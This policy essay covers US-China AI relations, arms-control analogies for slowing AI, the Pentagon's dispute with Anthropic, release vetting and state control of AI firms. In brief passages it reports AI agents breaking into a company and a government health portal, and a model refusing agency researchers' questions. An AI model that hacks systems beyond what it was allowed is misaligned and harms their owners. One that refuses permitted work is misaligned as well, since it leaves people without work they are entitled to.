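In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviets would accept only three.

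The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the Americans and Soviets moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before. A cap on visible data centres might likewise do little to slow AI development if developers put more effort into algorithms.

According to Sinha, Amodei offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced their first agreements in 1972, as the model for a speed limit on self-improvement. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States went on to put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later put multiple warheads on its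 own missiles.

SALT also ran into the problem of relative gains. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators accepted this partly because the United States led in bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. Many senators disliked the numbers, and Congress asked that future treaties give the two sides equal forces. An AI agreement might face the same complaint if it allowed China extra chips to make up for being behind.

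Sinha argues that SALT is a poor model for Amodei's speed limit, because satellites could count missiles but nothing can yet measure the rate of self-improvement. He is right about limiting the rate itself, but SALT is a better model for a cap on large training sites, which the two countries could agree on first. Governments also sometimes accept more intrusive checks than they once thought possible. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived next to a missile factory in each other's country. But that treaty came 24 years after the test ban, and Amodei fears serious damage from AI within 6 to 12 months.

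### The dialogue that began in September

The United States and China have started with steps much smaller than a slowdown. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Later that week at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to this and to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

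The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of their AI dialogue, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese called it the "AI Dialogue". Neither description mentions limits on AI development. The agreement was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered $30 billion of tariff reductions, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so a new trade dispute could easily disrupt it.

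In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. If they did, each would learn a little about how the other judges danger, which might make later promises easier to believe. But the warning system was still not working in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, and communication depended mostly on senior officials contacting each other directly.

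Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise slows AI development or includes a way to verify compliance. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue session planned for November took place.

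Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an alert channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. California already requires such reports, but federal law does not. One likely trigger for an alert, Triolo said, is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already attacked an American company, and Australia says one of them got into a government health data portal.

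Other experts would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An early warning would help the other government protect its hospitals and recognise that the attack was an accident. But it would also reveal to a rival what American or Chinese systems can do and where they fail, so officials might delay a warning when it was most useful. McGuire thinks the modest agreements of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to go further at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

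## Why governments protect their AI companies and seek control of them

If the United States and China both expect to keep racing, each needs strong AI companies and has a reason to shield its own from laws that might weaken them. But a government that depends on a few companies for military and intelligence work also wants power over them. The US government did both in 2026, resisting strict regulation of AI developers in general while trying to cut one of them off from every defence contractor in the country.

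### The national-champion argument

A national champion is a large company that a government protects because it competes with foreign rivals. The argument for treating AI companies this way has three steps:

1. Leadership in AI gives a country economic and military power.
2. Only very large companies can pay for the chips, data and staff that leadership requires.
3. Breaking up these companies, or regulating them strictly, would therefore weaken the country.

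Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have lobbied heavily for this view, according to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Corrigan accepts part of it, agreeing that large companies build some of the best models and are better placed than small ones to compete with Chinese companies that have close state support.

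The first step is weaker than governments tend to assume, since a lead of a few months may not turn into lasting power. The second is right that developers need an enormous amount of computing power, but wrong that they must belong to the company that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting data centres from other companies.

The third step does not follow from the other two. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the chips would keep running for a new owner. The country would lose the savings from running the two businesses together, and managers might spend a year or more on the separation. That delay is the best argument for the champions, because China is only six or seven months behind, but it is a much stronger reason to time a breakup carefully than to rule one out.

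Corrigan's main reply is that protection makes companies complacent. Suppose a dominant company earns $10 billion a year from a product and could replace it with a better one that earns $12 billion. The company would gain only $2 billion a year, so it may not develop the new product if development is expensive. A newcomer with nothing to replace would gain up to $12 billion. But too much competition can also discourage innovation, because rivals copy a new product before its inventor has recovered the cost. Economists therefore often describe the relationship between competition and innovation as an upside-down U, with the most innovation at some intermediate level of competition.

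Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture" in which every American developer builds similar models with similar weaknesses. He cites DeepSeek, which surprised American companies with a cheaper approach. But by his own account, American export controls forced DeepSeek to economise, so a shortage of chips may explain its efficiency better than competition does.

His argument about suppliers is stronger. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers at airports and hospitals. Defence officials have also complained that having too few suppliers weakens their bargaining position. Competition between AI companies lets the Pentagon buy from another when one refuses its terms.

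None of this supports a slowdown. Corrigan wants more competition because he thinks it would produce better AI faster. A legislator he persuades might support breaking up a cloud company and then oppose any limit on what the resulting companies could build.

### How the Pentagon protected AT&T, then failed to

The Justice Department twice tested a similar argument against AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone system. AT&T made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and did research at Bell Labs. In 1949 the department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company.

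The Defense Department objected to separating Western Electric from AT&T because Western Electric made anti-aircraft missiles and managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 it asked the Justice Department to postpone the antitrust case until the Korean War ended. The next year Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that a separation would harm vital military work. A congressional committee later reported that his letter drew on a memorandum from AT&T. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric.

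In return, AT&T had to stay out of most other industries and license its patents, which Corrigan says numbered more than 7,800. He cites research that found later innovation building on those patents rose 15% outside telecommunications, much of it by small and medium-sized companies. AT&T had been licensing the transistor since 1952, and Texas Instruments was selling silicon transistors by 1954, so Corrigan overstates the settlement's role when he credits it with creating the American semiconductor industry.

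The forced licensing of AT&T's patents in 1956 did much less for telephones than for other industries, because a company that used the patents to make a better telephone still had to sell it in a market that AT&T controlled. Similarly, access to Google's research would do little for a start-up that could not get chips or reach customers. In AI, forced licensing would also intensify the race by helping the runner-up catch the leader, a drawback it did not have in 1956.

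The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the attorney general to drop the case, arguing that the country needed a single company to run its communications in a war. This time the breakup went ahead. AT&T agreed to it in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later.

The difference was partly due to who made the decision. The attorney general had once been a director of an AT&T subsidiary, so he stayed out of the case. His antitrust chief, William Baxter, refused to drop it, and the White House never ordered him to. In September 1981 the judge, Harold Greene, declined to dismiss the government's case, and AT&T began to look likely to lose. The settlement also lifted most of the 1956 limits on AT&T entering other industries, including computers, which the company wanted.

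The terms of the breakup mattered too. The 1949 lawsuit would have separated AT&T from the factories that made weapons, but in 1984 AT&T kept Western Electric, most of Bell Labs and its long-distance network. The new local companies set up a joint contact point for emergencies, which addressed much of the military's practical concern. If the Pentagon opposed separating Microsoft from its stake in OpenAI, it would have to show which capability the country would lose, and a contract might preserve that capability.

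### Control without ownership

A government could take control of an AI developer by buying or seizing it, but the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so either would be very expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3.25 trillion, nearly half of annual federal spending, based on Anthropic's value when it went public and the valuation OpenAI recently sought. The researchers who make these companies valuable could also resign. A president can't easily take over an industry alone, either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

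Some researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually takes over particular decisions but leaves the owners in place. Officials mostly want to control military uses, foreign access and security, and they have several ways to do that without running the companies' commercial businesses.

| Instrument | How it gives officials control | Recent use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
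| Procurement terms | A company must accept the government's conditions to win a contract | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI | The company can decline the work |
| Security clearances | Officials decide which companies may handle secret work | Anthropic's Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of checks | They cover only classified work |
| Release vetting | Officials see a model before customers do and can delay it | A June 2026 executive order | Formally voluntary |
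| Equity stakes | Shares can bring votes, information or a veto | The government's purchase of about 10% of Intel in 2025 | The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| Emergency powers | The Defense Production Act can make a company put government orders first | A threat to Anthropic in February 2026 | Courts may reject an unusual use |

As critics point out, the obstacles to full ownership would matter less if officials became seriously alarmed about AI. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government took control of the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within two weeks. But those companies were close to collapse, so their shareholders had little left to defend. Gradual control is much more likely while AI developers remain valuable and mostly cooperative.

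An equity stake in an AI developer might give officials enough votes to slow the company down, but also a financial reason not to. If the government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a slowdown that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost taxpayers $20 billion.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District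 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history and notes that Anthropic could not enforce the limits itself, because it could not see how the Pentagon used its model or stop it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

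The Pentagon's own contract was a small part of Anthropic's income. At $100 million a year, it came to about 0.7% of the annualized revenue of $14 billion that Anthropic reported that month. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration has adopted "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.)

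Anthropic also gained customers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the announcement. By 1 May, they write, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did not limit what the Pentagon could do with AI, although it did limit how the Pentagon used Claude.

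The Pentagon had made its designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and the ban on contractors. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

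On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. The judges in the majority pointed to a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. A model that refused to work in the middle of an operation could get people killed. The majority held that this statute does not require bad intent by the developer, but the dissenting judge thought it does.

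The evidence about refusals was thin. Judge Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. But the ruling that lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and supply chain stands for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

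Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

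Neither side has softened its position. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record. Officials elsewhere in the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence.

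The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Judge Lin's ruling underrates what the military must be able to demand from an essential supplier. AFPI lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it can embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not justify barring a contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software.

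Officials could also apply the appeals court's reasoning to a slowdown. If a model can be a supply chain risk because it might stop working when the military needs it, they could argue that a developer is a risk too if it withdraws a model or delays an update for safety reasons. No official has yet made that argument about a pause.

### Vetting before release

The government has also moved towards requiring approval of models before their public release. In May 2026, after Anthropic previewed a model with unusual hacking ability, officials considered requiring government clearance for some frontier models. The National Law Review reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already signing voluntary testing agreements with developers.

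Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June called for a voluntary framework in which the government and developers would evaluate frontier models together. A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone. Harris and Cho report that the department lifted the order on 30 June.

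Eighteen days without a new product was a serious penalty for a company that earns most of its revenue from recent models. The penalty also showed that "voluntary" may mean little when officials can use export law against a developer that displeases them. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht thinks the administration overreacted because it felt left out. He adds that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to an earlier model and told OpenAI to delay the release of its GPT-5.6 models.

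Leicht expects informal requests to gradually become government control. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps decide which models need review, and the government has about four weeks to examine them. Officials who see a worrying result can then ask for a few more days, and a developer that fears harsher measures will agree, without any change in the law. He argues that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

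His evidence comes from a few incidents in one summer. Vetting has evidently not stopped releases, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models in September. But the administration declined to publish its framework, so outsiders cannot easily tell what officials asked for or what they would refuse. A drug company, by contrast, knows which trials the Food and Drug Administration requires and can appeal a rejection.

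Such vetting could delay products without slowing development much. Even if a four-week review held up every release, a developer could use the new model internally during that time to help build the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict this internal use.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and took over the intelligence agencies in August. He leads the group with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

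The group coordinates policy and is not a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and what role the government should play. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how companies report hacks and other failures to agencies, and recommend better responses, including under powers the government already has. Those powers include export controls and the Defense Production Act, so the group could recommend a good deal of intervention without needing new legislation.

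The group starts from the national-champion argument. Trump gave it the task of keeping America ahead, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton may still recommend stronger safeguards, as he thinks "you better get your arms around" something that is both an opportunity and a threat. But a group with that mission is unlikely to propose that American companies slow down.

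Its membership is also a problem because Michael, who wrote the memorandum that justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, now helps shape policy for Anthropic and its competitors. Ferguson's agency is investigating several AI companies while he helps lead a group that consults them. Putting these officials together may produce more consistent decisions, but it also leaves a company that has offended one of them with fewer other officials to appeal to.

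### When state control checks corporate power

State control can restrain a powerful company, or it can add the company's power to the government's. Counting companies does not show which is happening. A market with eight equal suppliers has a concentration index of 1,250, well below the level that American agencies call highly concentrated. But if one official can tell all eight what to build and whom to serve, an index of control would be closer to 10,000, the score for a monopoly.

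Government control is more likely to act as a check when officials apply a published rule to every company and their actions are subject to court review. A law requiring every frontier developer to pass the same tests would qualify. The order that took Fable 5 off the market did not, because it applied to one company and ended after private negotiations. Anthropic's lawsuits provided a partial check. Judge Lin's August ruling removed the most damaging penalty, but by then the company had spent months under threat, and it is still shut out of the Pentagon.

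Officials and company managers also have little reason to restrain each other when they want the same profits. The Trump administration negotiated a share of Nvidia's sales to China while deciding how much Nvidia could sell there. In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, the president pressed the board to bring him back.

Secrecy makes both kinds of abuse easier. Leicht wants civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share vetting with the NSA. If people outside the intelligence agencies can test models well, the agencies cannot claim that only they are qualified to decide. He also wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, and suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers and a new body to investigate AI incidents. Like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, this body could demand evidence but could not make rules.

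The dispute over surveillance shows why Congress matters. A limit in Anthropic's contract binds only Anthropic, and the Pentagon can get around it by hiring a competitor. AFPI also has a legitimate complaint that such a limit lets a private company decide what the military may do. If Congress banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would cover every supplier, and elected legislators would have made the decision. Until Congress does so, a company's refusal is a weak safeguard, but without it the executive alone would decide.

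### How China directs its AI companies

China's government uses many of the same tools with fewer limits. State-backed funds invest in chips and AI. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats, which gives officials a vote and access to information. A 2017 law requires companies to assist intelligence work when asked.

China has had a form of release vetting since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials check, among other things, how the model answers political questions. The rules do not cover research or internal use, so they control what Chinese users read much more than how fast companies improve their models.

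The largest difference is what a company can do when it disagrees with its government. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. He largely withdrew from public life, and in 2021 Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan in an antitrust case. Anthropic also suffered after criticising officials, but it took them to court, won part of its case and completed a record stock listing while the dispute continued.

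China has no single AI champion, despite state direction. In 2017 and 2018 the science ministry named a "national team" of AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the speech company iFlytek and the image-recognition company SenseTime. Alibaba remains a leading developer, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, were founded later. Several of China's strongest developers have competed fiercely with the companies the ministry chose, which supports Corrigan's view that a government should be wary of protecting today's leaders. Local governments also back rival projects, so Beijing's priorities do not always determine where the money goes.

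China's government could probably order a slowdown more easily than the US government, since it would not have to win 60 Senate votes or defend the order before an independent judge. It has already been willing to make its companies' work harder for other reasons. In 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips because the government wanted China to depend less on American suppliers, even though the domestic alternatives were less convenient.
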